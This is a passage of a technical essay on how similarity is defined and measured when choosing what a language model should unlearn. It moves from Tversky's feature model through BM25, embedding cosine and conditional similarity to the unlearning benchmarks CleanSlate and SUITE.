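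Explaining the asymmetry between countries also requires assuming that people focus on the subject of the comparison, so that *α* is larger than *β*. In an example from Tversky and Gati, a toy train is quite similar to a real train because real trains have most of its features. A real train is less similar to a toy train because it has many features that the toy lacks, and these count heavily when the real train is the subject. The asymmetry vanishes if *α* and *β* are equal, or if both things stand out equally. The question "How similar are *a* and *b* to each other?" gives people no reason to focus on one more than the other, so the model predicts symmetry.

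Tversky also tested whether the features some people list can predict how similar other people find things. Forty students had 70 seconds per vehicle to list the features of twelve vehicles, from a bus to a sled, and together they named 324 features. Another 48 students rated how similar the vehicles were. Counts of common and distinctive features had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings, where 1 would be perfect. Weighting each feature by how many students had mentioned it raised the correlation to 0.87.

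That is a good result for such a crude method, but it doesn't explain why the students listed those features and not others. Tversky acknowledged that people know far more about any object than they use in a given task, and that they first extract a short list of relevant features. Tversky's model starts from that list, so Goodman's demand to state the respect in which things are similar applies earlier, when people select the features.

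### One threshold and two answers

Suppose *a* is a short news item about Ruiz that contains four facts, and *b* is a long profile of her that contains ten. Three facts appear in both. Each fact is one feature of weight 1, and *θ* = 1, *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.1.

| | News item compared with profile, *S*(*a*,*b*) | Profile compared with news item, *S*(*b*,*a*) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared facts | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
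| Facts only in the subject | −0.5 × 1 = −0.5 | −0.5 × 7 = −3.5 |
| Facts only in the referent | −0.1 × 7 = −0.7 | −0.1 × 1 = −0.1 |
| Similarity | 1.8 | −0.6 |

In a removal, the candidate is the subject and the target is the referent. With a threshold of 0, a developer who targets the profile also removes the news item, while a developer who targets the news item keeps the profile. The two developers use the same texts, weights and threshold, and differ only in which text they call the target. If *α* and *β* were both 0.3, the score would be 0.6 in either direction.

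Changing the scale doesn't help. Tversky also gave a version that stays between 0 and 1, which divides the weight of the shared features by the sum of that weight, *αf*(*A*−*B*) and *βf*(*B*−*A*). The two scores become 3/4.2 = 0.71 and 3/6.6 = 0.45, so a threshold of 0.5 still separates them.

A developer therefore has to state the direction of comparison, but should not simply copy the direction that people favour. Tversky meant his model to describe how people judge similarity, and their judgments are a poor guide for this purpose. If the three shared facts include the diagnosis, the profile reveals it just as the news item does, whatever else the profile contains. With human-like weights, the profile still falls outside the scope because it is long. To protect Ruiz's privacy, extra material in a candidate should not lower its similarity score, which means setting *α* to 0. The profile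 then scores 3 − 0.1 = 2.9 against the news item and falls within the scope.

The wording of the question can also shift the weights. Tversky and Gati gave students 20 choices between a pair of well-known countries and a pair of less familiar ones. Thirty students picked the pair that was more similar, and another thirty picked the pair that was more different. The two percentages for each well-known pair would add up to 100 if difference were just the opposite of similarity, but on average they added up to 113.5. For example, 67% of the first group chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal as the more similar pair, and 70% of the second group chose them as the more different pair. The students knew more about the two Germanys, so they could think of more shared features and more differences, and they seem to have attended more to whichever kind the question asked for. In the same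 way, a reviewer looking for texts to remove and a reviewer looking for texts to spare could pick the same one.

### What else is on the list

Tversky argued that the similarity between two things depends on what surrounds them. All real animals share the feature "real", so it is useless for sorting them, but it becomes useful if a mermaid and a centaur are added to the list. Tversky's diagnosticity principle is that people give more weight to features that help them sort the things in front of them, so *f* in his model changes with the list.

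Tversky and Gati tested a simple form of this with neighbouring countries. Students rated the similarity of pairs such as Italy and Switzerland, either in a list of pairs from one continent or in a list that mixed European with American pairs. Being European doesn't distinguish any country from the others in an all-European list. The same pairs received higher similarity ratings in the mixed lists, by an average of 0.57 points out of 20.

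In another experiment students chose the country most similar to Austria. Tversky reports these choices from two groups, which saw lists that differed in one country:

| Choice | List with Poland | List with Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 49% | 14% |
| Hungary | 36% | 60% |
| Poland | 15% | not listed |
| Norway | not listed | 26% |

When students sorted four countries into two pairs, they mostly put Austria with Sweden if Poland was in the set, and almost always with Hungary if Norway was. Tversky concluded that the grouping changed how similar the countries seemed. Across 20 such sets, the average shift was 9 percentage points.

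The shift could also be a substitution effect, in which similar options split the votes. Imagine that a hundred people compare a neutral face with smiling and frowning ones, and that fifty always find it more like a frown and fifty more like a smile. If the list has one frown and two smiles, the frown gets 50 votes and each smile about 25. If it has two frowns and one smile, the smile gets 50 and each frown about 25. The votes shift although nobody's judgment of similarity has changed. In the Austrian case, suppose that everyone who chose Norway would have chosen Sweden if Norway had been missing. Sweden would then have had 40% instead of 14%, and its drop from 49% would have been 9 points instead of 35.

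Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, tried to separate the two explanations. They published their plan in advance so that they couldn't pick a convenient analysis later, and repeated both the face and the country experiments, once with Dutch students and once with American online workers. Each of the four studies had about 200 or more participants, split between two lists, compared with Tversky's 100 for the faces and 70 for the countries. After choosing the most similar item, participants ranked all the options. A ranking shows whether someone puts the frown above the smile regardless of how many frowns are on the list, so substitution can't distort it.

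The choices reproduced Tversky's pattern, though more weakly. Across the four studies the effect was *d* = 0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.43 (*d* measures a difference in units of the spread between results, and 0.2 is usually considered small). In the rankings it fell to 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.25, so there was no detectable effect. For countries the average shift was about one percentage point, in opposite directions in the two samples. The American group that saw the faces was the exception, with a shift of 17.5 points even in the rankings. Evers and Lakens can't explain this, but suggest that it is a false positive or that the principle works only for features people can see, not for things they know.

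### How a comparison supplies its own respects

Similarity may still depend on context even though the principle about groups failed. In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) accept Goodman's point that things are similar only in particular respects, and ask where people get those respects. Part of their answer is that people find them while comparing, by noticing a property of one thing and checking whether the other has it too.

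In their first experiment, 24 students listed what pairs of drawings had in common and how they differed. Some drawings were deliberately ambiguous. One looked like a comb with either three or four prongs, depending on whether a stub at the end was counted. Half the students saw it next to a shape with three clear prongs and half next to a shape with four. Students tended to describe the ambiguous drawing in a way that matched its neighbour. On average, 15.75 descriptions per set matched the neighbour and 4.86 conflicted with it. This held even when students listed differences. For example, they would say that one of the four prongs was bent rather than that there were only three.

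When the drawings were unambiguous, the result reversed, and students mostly mentioned how the two differed. So a neighbour can shape how people interpret an item only if the item leaves room for interpretation, as many sentences do. "Ruiz spent March 2019 on ward 6" probably reads as medical information next to a sentence about her epilepsy, and as a remark about attendance next to a list of missed council meetings.

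Medin and colleagues found a related effect with words when they had people rate how similar "sunrise" is to "sunset" and to "sunbeam". When each person saw only one pair, "sunset" got the lower rating, presumably because sunrise and sunset are at opposite ends of the day. When people saw both pairs together, "sunset" got the higher rating, since the comparison with "sunbeam" makes it obvious how much a sunrise and a sunset share.

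Medin and colleagues also answer Goodman's complaint that the word "similar" is superfluous once we state the respect in which things are similar. Most judgements of similarity combine many properties, and how people combine them is a fact about people that no single respect describes. Combining them includes deciding which features of one thing correspond to which features of the other. If one person wears a striped shirt and another wears a plain shirt with striped trousers, it isn't obvious whether "striped" counts as a match. This is a fair defence of similarity as a subject for psychology. It helps a developer less, because a comparison can supply the respects only after someone has decided which things to compare.

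Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt (1997), in *Similarity in context*, found that the set of options can even make people's choices circular. Students saw a wedge shape and chose which of two others was more like it. The shapes differed in angle, size and colour. Each of three options, *A*, *B* and *C*, was much closer to the original wedge than one rival on one dimension, but slightly less close on the other two. In 61% of choices, students went by the dimension with the large difference. As a result, 25 of the 58 students preferred *B* to *A*, *C* to *B* and *A* to *C*. Such choices give no most similar option and no ranking to which a threshold could be applied. But the experimenters had adjusted the shapes for each student so that no dimension dominated, and pilot tests without this adjustment produced no circular choices.

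In a second experiment, Goldstone and colleagues varied a third option that almost nobody chose. This shifted choices between the other two by only one or two percentage points, mostly in the opposite direction from what Tversky's grouping account predicts. They suggest that people give more weight to a dimension on which the options take many different values.

### How much weight each finding can bear

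The advice to compare every candidate with the original target has the strongest support, because similarity can drift along a chain even if all three axioms hold. The advice to state the direction of comparison is nearly as well supported, because people's judgments were asymmetric for countries, letters and Morse signals. Those asymmetries are small, but the weights in a scoring rule can produce ones as large as in the Ruiz example.

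It is harder to judge how much context matters. The mixed lists of countries, the ambiguous drawings and the sunrise ratings all suggest that it does, but the best-known evidence, from the choices about Austria, mostly disappears when people rank the options. Substitution can still change which texts a developer removes. If reviewers pick the one text most similar to the target, two near-identical paraphrases may split the vote and let a less similar text win. Rating each candidate separately prevents this, but context can still affect the ratings. A candidate may get a lower rating when someone sees it alone than when it appears next to others, as "sunset" did, so a developer who reports the ratings should also report what the reviewers saw.

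## Sameness measured by shared wording and by embeddings

A computer program can compare far more texts than human raters could read, and unlike them, it can apply one fixed rule to every pair. The simplest programs compare wording. Others compare embeddings, so they can also detect the same information expressed in different words.

### Shared words

Under exact match, the strictest rule, two passages count as the same only if every character is identical, so an extra space or a changed capital letter makes them different. A looser rule counts shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. Suppose the target is the sentence "Councillor Ana Ruiz was treated for epilepsy in 2019". The sentence "Tom Hale was treated for epilepsy in 2019" shares a run of six words with it. The paraphrase "In 2019 Councillor Ruiz received care for her epilepsy" shares no run longer than "in 2019". A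 developer who removes every text that shares a run of five words with the target would remove the sentence about Hale and keep the paraphrase about Ruiz.

BM25, a formula that search engines have used for decades, ignores word order. It scores a document by adding up a contribution from each word *w* in the query:

score = Σ rarity(*w*) × *f*(*k* + 1) / (*f* + *kL*)

Here *f* is the number of times *w* occurs in the document. *L* equals 1 for a document of average length and rises with length, so that long documents don't score higher just because they contain more words. The constant *k* limits the effect of repetition. With *k* = 1.5 and a document of average length, one occurrence of a word contributes 1 times its rarity, two contribute 1.43 times and ten contribute 2.17 times. Rare words count for more, so "epilepsy" outweighs "treated". BM25 takes most of its weights from word counts,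 which are unrelated to anyone's reasons for removing knowledge.

### A song in a training corpus

When a publisher wants a model to stop reciting a song, shared wording is the right measure of sameness. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) tested whether a search by wording can turn such a request into a good forget set. Their benchmark, CleanSlate, contains 4,616 songs from the Billboard charts of 1970 to 2025 and 50 books. The aim is for a model to stop completing the requested works word for word, while still being able to answer questions about them and complete other works.

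They first measured what each of six models could reproduce. They cut every work into overlapping windows of 200 characters, gave the model the first 100 characters and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 100. They counted a window as extractable if that probability was at least one in a thousand. A request then listed 50 works that the model could partly reproduce (38 for one model, which could reproduce fewer).

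A program then searched a large body of training text for passages that matched the requested works and made a forget set from them, a step that most benchmarks skip. An unlearning algorithm adjusted the model to make those passages less likely. Jha and colleagues then counted the extractable windows again, both in the requested works and in all the others. They also tested the model's general abilities and asked it factual questions, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep.

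The search is hard because a song's text appears in many kinds of documents. Jha and colleagues found lines from "Never Gonna Give You Up" in a Python file, a newspaper report on a flash mob, a programming answer that used them as filler text, and a review of a sandwich. In one training corpus, matching runs of five or more words covered 94.2% of the song and came from at least 147 documents. Some matching text is older than the song it matches. Runs of at least seven words covering about a fifth of "Red Terror" by The Weeknd appeared in a corpus from before its release, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. Two models could complete parts of another of his songs, "Drive", although it came out after their training and there was no copy to find. Its chorus repeats so much that the first half of a passage is enough to predict the second.

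With BM25 searches of pretraining data, extractable windows fell by an average of 21.4% in the requested works and 23.4% in works that nobody had asked to remove. The results varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 8B lost 28.9% of its windows in the requested works and 51.2% in the others, OLMo 3 32B lost 43.1% and 30.8%, and two models hardly changed. Searching another corpus for long exact matches gave similar averages of 21.6% and 26.2%.

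To check whether the search had missed too much, Jha and colleagues ran a stress test that skipped it and put every window of the requested works into the forget set. Extractable windows fell by 99.4% in those works, but also by 86.3% in other works. Llama 3.1 8B's score on a set of reasoning tasks fell by 37.6 percentage points. So the effect spread beyond the requested works even when the forget set matched them word for word.

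The result depends partly on the unlearning algorithm. On three of the models, the same BM25 forget sets reduced requested windows by 10.5% with SimNPO, which produced the figures above, and by 98.2% with UNDIAL, but UNDIAL also removed 83.5% of the other windows. The retain set may matter as well. It contained only Wikipedia text, so it gave the algorithms no lyrics to preserve. A retain set of other songs might have limited the damage, but Jha and colleagues did not try one. A better search could not have fixed the stress test, however, because the forget set there was already the target text. The rest of the damage follows a model's internal associations, which no comparison of wording can measure.

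### From words to vectors

An embedding's list of numbers is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow. The simplest kind has one position for every word in the dictionary, with a 1 if the text contains the word and a 0 if it doesn't. The usual way to compare two vectors *x* and *y* is cosine similarity:

cos(*x*, *y*) = (*x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ + …) / (|*x*| × |*y*|)

The top line is the dot product of the vectors. |*x*| is the length of *x*, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result depends only on the vectors' directions, not their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

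With ones and zeros, the dot product is the number of shared words, and each length is the square root of a text's number of different words. If one leaves out small words and treats "treats" and "treated" as one word, the Ruiz sentence has six words: councillor, Ana, Ruiz, treat, epilepsy and 2019. Tom Hale's sentence has five and shares three, which gives 3/√(6 × 5) = 0.55. The seven candidates from the Ruiz case come out as follows, with short sentences made up for those that had none:

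| Candidate | Longest shared run of words | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Paraphrase | 2 | 0.67 |
| 2. "Which councillor was treated for epilepsy in 2019?" | 6 | 0.82 |
| 3. "Ruiz spent March 2019 on ward 6" | 1 | 0.33 |
| 3. "Ward 6 treats only epilepsy" | 1 | 0.41 |
| 4. "Councillor Ana Ruiz was elected in 2021" | 4 | 0.55 |
| 5. "Tom Hale was treated for epilepsy in 2019" | 6 | 0.55 |
| 6. "Epilepsy causes seizures" | 1 | 0.24 |
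| 7. "Ana Ruiz writes novels" | 2 | 0.41 |

The paraphrase scores better here than under the rule about shared runs. The statements about Ruiz's election and the stranger's treatment tie, because the first shares the person with the target and the second shares the illness.

Vectors of this kind miss synonyms, so they show no similarity between "seizure disorder" and "epilepsy". Modern embeddings come from a neural network, which produces a vector for each token. Averaging these vectors, or taking the last one, gives a list of perhaps 768 numbers for a text of any length. The individual numbers have no obvious meaning. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, convert them to axes that are easier to interpret, then treat cosine similarity as the sum of the similarities along each axis. This resembles Tversky's weighted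 count of shared features, except that training sets the weights.

Most text embedders learn from pairs. *Focusing Condition* (Cheng, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes how training pulls the vectors of positive pairs together and pushes those of negative pairs apart. Two texts therefore end up close when they resemble each other in the same way as the pairs somebody labelled as positive. If the positive pairs are texts about the same person, the text about Ruiz's election will move towards the target; if they are texts about the same illness, the text about Tom Hale will. Someone still chose which kind of likeness counts, but they did so before the removal request arrived, perhaps at another company and for another purpose.

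A cosine similarity threshold then sets the scope. A threshold of 0.8 includes every text whose vector lies within about 37 degrees of the target's, and a threshold of 0.9 includes those within about 26 degrees. Neither angle corresponds to "the same information", and a fixed threshold can be stricter for some texts than for others. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) finds in a statistical analysis that, for words used in the same meaning, cosine similarity falls by about 0.01 each time a word's frequency doubles. At that rate, a word a thousand times as common would score about 0.1 lower, a difference as large as the gap between the two thresholds.

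Document length causes a bigger problem, as it did with human-like weights in Tversky's model. If a profile of Ruiz contains 600 different words, including all six from the target sentence, its word-vector cosine with the target is only 6/√(6 × 600) = 0.1. A developer can reduce this effect by splitting documents into short passages first, as Jha and colleagues did before their BM25 searches.

### Identical predictions with different cosines

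Cosine similarity can also depend on arbitrary details of training. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) showed this for factor models, which streaming services and shops can use to recommend items. Such a model gives every user and every item a vector, and predicts how much a user will like an item by taking the dot product of their vectors.

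Two dimensions are enough to see the problem. Let a user have the vector (2, 1), and let two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). The predictions are 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 for the first film and 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1 for the second. Now multiply the first number of every film by some *s* and divide the first number of every user by *s*. The two changes cancel in every dot product, so no prediction changes. But the films' vectors are now (*s*, 1) and (*s*, −1), and the cosine between them is

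(*s*² − 1) / (*s*² + 1)

| *s* | User | Films | Predictions | Cosine between the films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (2/3, 1) | (3, 1) and (3, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0.8 |
| 1/3 | (6, 1) | (1/3, 1) and (1/3, −1) | 3 and 1 | −0.8 |

All three describe the same model, and the choice of *s* determines whether the films appear nearly identical, unrelated or nearly opposite. Steck and colleagues give an extreme case in which a permissible rescaling gives every pair of different items a similarity of zero.

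The penalty for large numbers, which developers add so that a model doesn't fit chance patterns in the data, determines whether training picks one of these descriptions. If it applies only to the product of the two sets of vectors, rescaling doesn't change the penalty and the cosines are arbitrary. If it applies to the user vectors and the item vectors separately, rescaling does change it, so training has a single best solution, apart from rotations, which don't affect cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the cosines of that solution are the best measure of meaning.

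Their proof covers linear factor models with the first kind of penalty. They expect, but don't prove, similar or worse problems in deep networks, which would include text embedders. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem is using cosine on vectors that weren't trained for it. Contrastive text embedders usually set every vector's length to 1 during training, so a rescaling would give some vectors the wrong length.

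This reply is right for typical embedders, though the proof needs items that point in enough different directions. If the two films' original vectors are shortened to length 1, multiplying their first numbers by √1.6 and their second numbers by √0.4 keeps both lengths at 1 but raises the cosine from 0 to 0.6. A third film at (1, 0) would rule this out, because its length would change. With thousands of varied texts, the ambiguity is unlikely to remain. A developer should therefore check how an embedder was trained before using its cosines to set a scope. Even when training leaves only one possible set of cosines, they still depend on the pairs the embedder learned from.

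### Writing the respect into the comparison

Goodman's demand to name the respect in which two things are similar has a direct counterpart in language research. In *C-STS*, Deshpande, Jimenez and colleagues (2023) had people rate how similar two sentences are under a stated condition. One pair has a sentence about a windsurfer and a sentence about a surfer on a wave. The pair scores 5 out of 5 under the condition "the base of the object", because both people stand on a similar board. It scores 1 under "the way the object is propelled", because wind moves one and a wave moves the other.

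Deshpande and colleagues write an ordinary rating, one without a condition, as a weighted average:

sim(*x*, *y*) = *w*₁sim₁(*x*, *y*) + *w*₂sim₂(*x*, *y*) + …

Each simᵢ is the similarity in one respect, and the weights add up to 1. Nobody states the weights, and each rater may use different ones. Two raters could therefore agree on how similar the surfer sentences are in each respect and still give them different scores. A rater who gives the board a weight of 0.9 and the propulsion 0.1 would score them 4.6, while one with the opposite weights would score them 1.4.

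The data set has 18,908 items, each with two image captions, a condition and a rating. Models did badly on it in 2023. The best version of the embedder SimCSE reached a rank correlation of 47.5 with the human ratings, where 100 is perfect agreement, compared with 88 on a standard test without conditions. GPT-4 reached 43.6.

Some of the fault was in the ratings. *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity* (2024) reports a new annotation of the 2,834 validation items. In *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* (2025), Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala checked 300 of the original training ratings and judged 23% of them inaccurate. They had language models reword the conditions and rate the pairs again, then averaged the new ratings with the old. A model trained on the revised data scored 73.9 on a cleaned test set, up from 69.7 with the original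 training data.

Even with a stated condition, raters did not always agree on how similar two sentences were. They interpreted the many conditions that begin with "the number of" in two ways. When one sentence mentioned two people and the other three, some raters gave a high score because the numbers were close, and others gave a low score because they differed. Zhang and colleagues had to adopt the rule that only equal numbers are similar. Goodman's example of suitcases weighing 20 and 20.1 kilograms requires the same choice.

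A condition can also have only a partial effect on the vector. The usual method is to prompt a language model to express a text in one word in terms of the condition, and take the vector it computes at that point. On a data set of tweets, Cheng and colleagues found that these conditional vectors had an average cosine of 0.763 with vectors of the same texts without any condition. A developer who asks for similarity "in terms of the patient" may thus get scores that still depend a good deal on other aspects of the texts. Cheng and colleagues compute both vectors partway through the network and subtract the unconditioned part. Without any training on the task, this raised the correlation on C-STS only from 36.2 to 37.9.

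A different kind of condition removes words from the comparison. In *Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)* (2026), Albayrakoglu compares two texts after deleting the words that one of them shares with a third. If the third text is a leaflet on how doctors treat epilepsy, deleting "treat" and "epilepsy" leaves Tom Hale's sentence and the Ruiz target with only "2019" in common, which is a sensible outcome. If the third text is a list of events in 2019, they would still share "epilepsy" but not "2019". The method needs no threshold to decide which words are shared, but Albayrakoglu advises reading the scores only as rankings, so a developer would still have to choose a cutoff.

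### Matching questions to stored requests

Some systems apply a similarity threshold to every question a user asks. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early one, SERAC, which was designed to correct facts rather than remove them. SERAC leaves the main model unchanged and stores each correction, for example that Boris Johnson is the British prime minister. A small network called a scope classifier estimates the probability that a stored correction applies to a new question. If the probability is at least 0.5, a second small model receives the correction along with the question and answers. Otherwise the main model answers.

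Mitchell and colleagues define the scope of a correction as all the inputs whose true answer it affects, including rephrasings and questions such as where Johnson is prime minister. They acknowledge that the correct scope may be unknown or ambiguous, so in practice the classifier learns it from examples of inputs inside and outside it.

In one set of questions, the classifier recognised 98.5% of the easy ones within the scope of the correction but only 85.5% of the hard ones, which require some inference from it. In a fact-checking task, it correctly excluded 99.3% of unrelated claims but only 70.6% of those that closely resembled the correction. Comparing separate embeddings worked less well than processing both texts together in one network. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a fixed-length vector may barely reflect the difference between 105,000 and 111,000 deaths from coronavirus.

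*CURaTE* (Bae, Lee and Yang, April 2026) uses the same arrangement for unlearning. The system stores an embedding of every removal request. When a user asks a question, it embeds the question and computes the cosine similarity with each stored request. If the highest similarity is at or above a threshold (0.8 or 0.9, depending on the benchmark), the user gets a refusal such as "I don't know". The main model still has the knowledge, so the system only restricts its answers and gives no protection if someone obtains the model itself.

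The standard of sameness comes from the training pairs. Bae and colleagues started from 6,000 ordinary questions and had a language model write two variants of each. One was a paraphrase with the same answer, and the other looked similar but had a different answer. Training pulled the embeddings of the paraphrases together and pushed those of the look-alikes apart until their cosine similarity was 0.5 or less. Across four benchmarks, 90% of the finished system's refusals were correct, and it refused 93% of the questions it should have refused. When the researchers replaced the look-alikes with unrelated questions, the system refused nearly every question it should have, but only 58% of its refusals were correct. The network and the starting questions were the same, so the difference came from the choice of non-matching questions.

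These are good results, but the tests somewhat favour the system. Bae and colleagues tested it on paraphrases of stored requests and on look-alikes with different answers, which is the distinction it had learned. In one benchmark the target was biology, and the system stored more than a thousand biology questions. Its success with paraphrases of those questions does not show how it would handle other biology questions.

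"Same answer" is also an awkward standard for Ruiz. Suppose she submits the question "What was Councillor Ruiz treated for in 2019?" The answer is epilepsy. Candidate 2 asks "Which councillor was treated for epilepsy in 2019?", and the answer is Ana Ruiz. The two questions reveal the same fact but have different answers, so the training rule calls for pushing them apart. The developer could store both questions, but someone would have to think of the second one.

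### Where the ward facts fall

Embeddings have strong practical advantages in speed and consistency. CURaTE's embedder has about 109 million parameters, which is very small compared with language models. CURaTE processed a batch of requests in 0.04 seconds, while most rival methods took three minutes or more, and it added 0.01 seconds to each user's question. The embedder also gives the same pair of texts the same score every time, whereas Tversky's students varied in how similar they judged the same pair to be.

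A developer can also log the request, the question, the score and the threshold, so that an auditor or Ruiz herself could have the decision checked. Bae and colleagues point out that one adjustable number lets a developer choose openly between wrongful refusals and leaks. The effects of settings can be much harder to foresee in methods that alter a model's parameters.

An audit of this kind can confirm that a question scored 0.83 against a threshold of 0.8, but the score doesn't show in what respect the texts are similar, which the embedding model learned from thousands of training pairs. The same threshold also works better on some tasks than others. With 0.8 on all four benchmarks, CURaTE's F1 score, which combines wrongful refusals and misses, ranged from 0.80 to 0.96. Users can also get around the threshold by splitting a question into parts. At 0.8, CURaTE caught 41% of these attempts.

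The ward facts are a harder problem than any of these. A removal meant to protect Ruiz's medical privacy should cover them (candidate 3) before it covers the treatment of a stranger, Tom Hale (candidate 5). But Hale's sentence differs from the target only in the person named. The illness, event, year and grammar are the same, so an embedder trained on texts about the same subject is likely to place it close to the target. Each ward fact has much less in common with the target, and neither reveals the diagnosis on its own. In the table of word vectors, the ward facts score 0.33 and 0.41, against 0.55 for Hale's sentence.

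Joining the two ward facts into one text raises their score to 0.58, just above Tom Hale's, but the rise comes from shared words, not the inference. If the second sentence were about ward 7, a reader could no longer work out Ruiz's illness, yet the score would fall only to 0.54. Learned embeddings are better than word counts, but SERAC's classifier also had trouble with inferences and near-identical texts. Training on pairs that require inference might help if the system processed both ward facts together. But in a training corpus they may be in different documents, and a program that compares one document at a time with the target would never process them together.

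Comparing the documents with each other as well would not be enough. Albayrakoglu treats three texts as overlapping regions of equal size and shows that their sizes and pairwise overlaps give only six equations for seven unknown areas, so the size of the overlap common to all three is also needed. For Ruiz, a threshold low enough to catch both ward facts separately (0.33 in the table) would also remove her election, Tom Hale's treatment and the novelist.

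## What a model treats as the same when it is made to forget

An unlearning algorithm changes parameters that the model also uses for other answers. Even a forget set that matches the request exactly, as in Jha and colleagues' stress test, can therefore damage the model's knowledge of works that nobody asked to remove.

### Why forgetting one thing changes another

The simplest unlearning algorithm is gradient ascent. It uses the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a text. The gradient of the loss is a list with one number per parameter, which gives how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Ordinary training lowers the loss, whereas gradient ascent raises it on the forget set *F*:

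new parameters = old parameters + *η* *g*(*F*)

Here *g*(*F*) is the gradient for the forget set and *η* is the size of the step. The same step can also change the model's loss on other texts. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, give the approximate change for any other set of texts *D*:

change in loss on *D* ≈ *η* × (*g*(*F*) · *g*(*D*))

The expression in brackets is a dot product, as in cosine similarity. Suppose a model has only two parameters, *η* is 0.1 and the target's gradient is (2, 1). For a text with gradient (1, 1), the loss rises by 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, so the model gets worse at it. For a text with gradient (1, −2), the loss doesn't change, because 2 − 2 = 0. For a text with gradient (−1, 0), the loss falls by 0.2, so the model gets better at it.

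This dot product is in effect a measure of similarity that nobody chose. Two texts are similar by this measure if the same parameter changes would make the model worse at both, whatever the texts are about. An instruction such as "remove only the diagnosis" is not in the equation, so it can affect the result only through the examples in the forget set and through a retain set, on which the developer trains the model in the opposite direction.

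The measure is symmetric, unlike the judgments of Tversky's students. If a small step against *a* damages *b*, an equal step against *b* does the same damage to *a*. But the equation holds only for a single small step, because the gradients change afterward. Kim and colleagues use it to predict which texts unlearning will damage and in what order, but not by how much. Researchers have to carry out a full run of unlearning and test the model to find out what it does.

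### The Challenger disaster and its neighbours

Peleg and colleagues built a benchmark, SUITE, to test what else changes when a model unlearns a topic. Its four topics are the Challenger disaster of 1986, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and the legal guardianship of Britney Spears. The last two resemble the Ruiz case, since the model should forget sensitive details about a person and keep the rest.

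For each topic they drew up 25 facts with the help of a language model and checked them by hand. Each fact has three kinds of question:

- A direct question names the topic, for example by asking how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart.
- A reverse question gives the fact and asks for the topic, for example which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.
- An indirect question leaves out the name and relies on other clues, for example by asking how many seconds into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred.

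Every question comes in ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank versions. A fact counts as forgotten only if none of them brings it out.

The questions the model should still answer fall into 16 tiers by distance from the topic. For the Challenger disaster, tier 0 covers the shuttle but not the disaster. Nearby tiers cover subjects such as the shuttle Columbia, and more distant ones cover other accidents and space missions. Some further questions share only their form with the forgotten ones, such as how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres. Others share only a word, such as a question about the depth of Challenger Deep in the Pacific. The last group tests general knowledge.

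SUITE therefore tests separately several kinds of similarity that a single embedding score would combine. The tiers are themselves a standard for what counts as the same, which a language model proposed and people corrected. Peleg and colleagues suggest that a developer who needs to remove knowledge from only one model could ask that model which topics are related.

To see what earlier benchmarks missed, the researchers cut SUITE's training data down to imitate one of them. The reduced data has only direct questions about the disaster and retain questions from tiers 1 to 5. They ran six unlearning methods on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, first with the reduced data and then with the full data. The full data adds reverse questions, tier 0, tiers 6 to 10 and the questions that share only form or a word. Indirect questions appear only in the tests.

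GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. NPO and PDU also make the target answers less likely, by different formulas. RMU disturbs the model's internal activity when it processes target text. JensUn and its successor JensUn++, which Peleg and colleagues developed, train the model to refuse. The table shows the percentage of the 25 facts that still came out, and the percentage of retain questions that the model answered correctly:

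| Method | Facts known, older data: direct questions | Older data: direct or indirect | Older data: any question | SUITE data: any question | Retain accuracy, older data | Retain accuracy, SUITE data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 51.1 | 51.1 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 12 | 16 | 4 | 23.8 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 96 | 12 | 40.8 | 39.8 |
| PDU | 12 | 24 | 92 | 36 | 39.5 | 46.8 |
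| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 46.9 | 49.8 |
| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 45.7 | 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 47.1 | 50.5 |

With the older data, RMU looks nearly perfect if one asks only direct questions, which brought out 4% of the facts. Adding indirect questions raised this to 80%, and reverse questions brought out every fact. RMU also forgot too much. It produced gibberish for all ten test questions that used the word "Challenger" in an unrelated context, including one about the Dodge car and one about the letters in the word. When Peleg and colleagues wrote "challenger" with a small *c*, the same model gave readable answers, though often wrong ones, so it had apparently learned to react to the capitalised word. Most of the questions that still brought out facts about the disaster did not contain that word.

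GradDiff's damage spread to questions that resembled the forgotten ones only in sentence form, where accuracy fell from 36% to 6%. All six methods reduced accuracy on tier 0 from 44% to 16% or less, and four left the model with no correct answers there. A test of general knowledge would have missed most of this damage, because accuracy on it stayed within two points of the original model's 86% under every method except GradDiff.

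### Training data that marks the boundary

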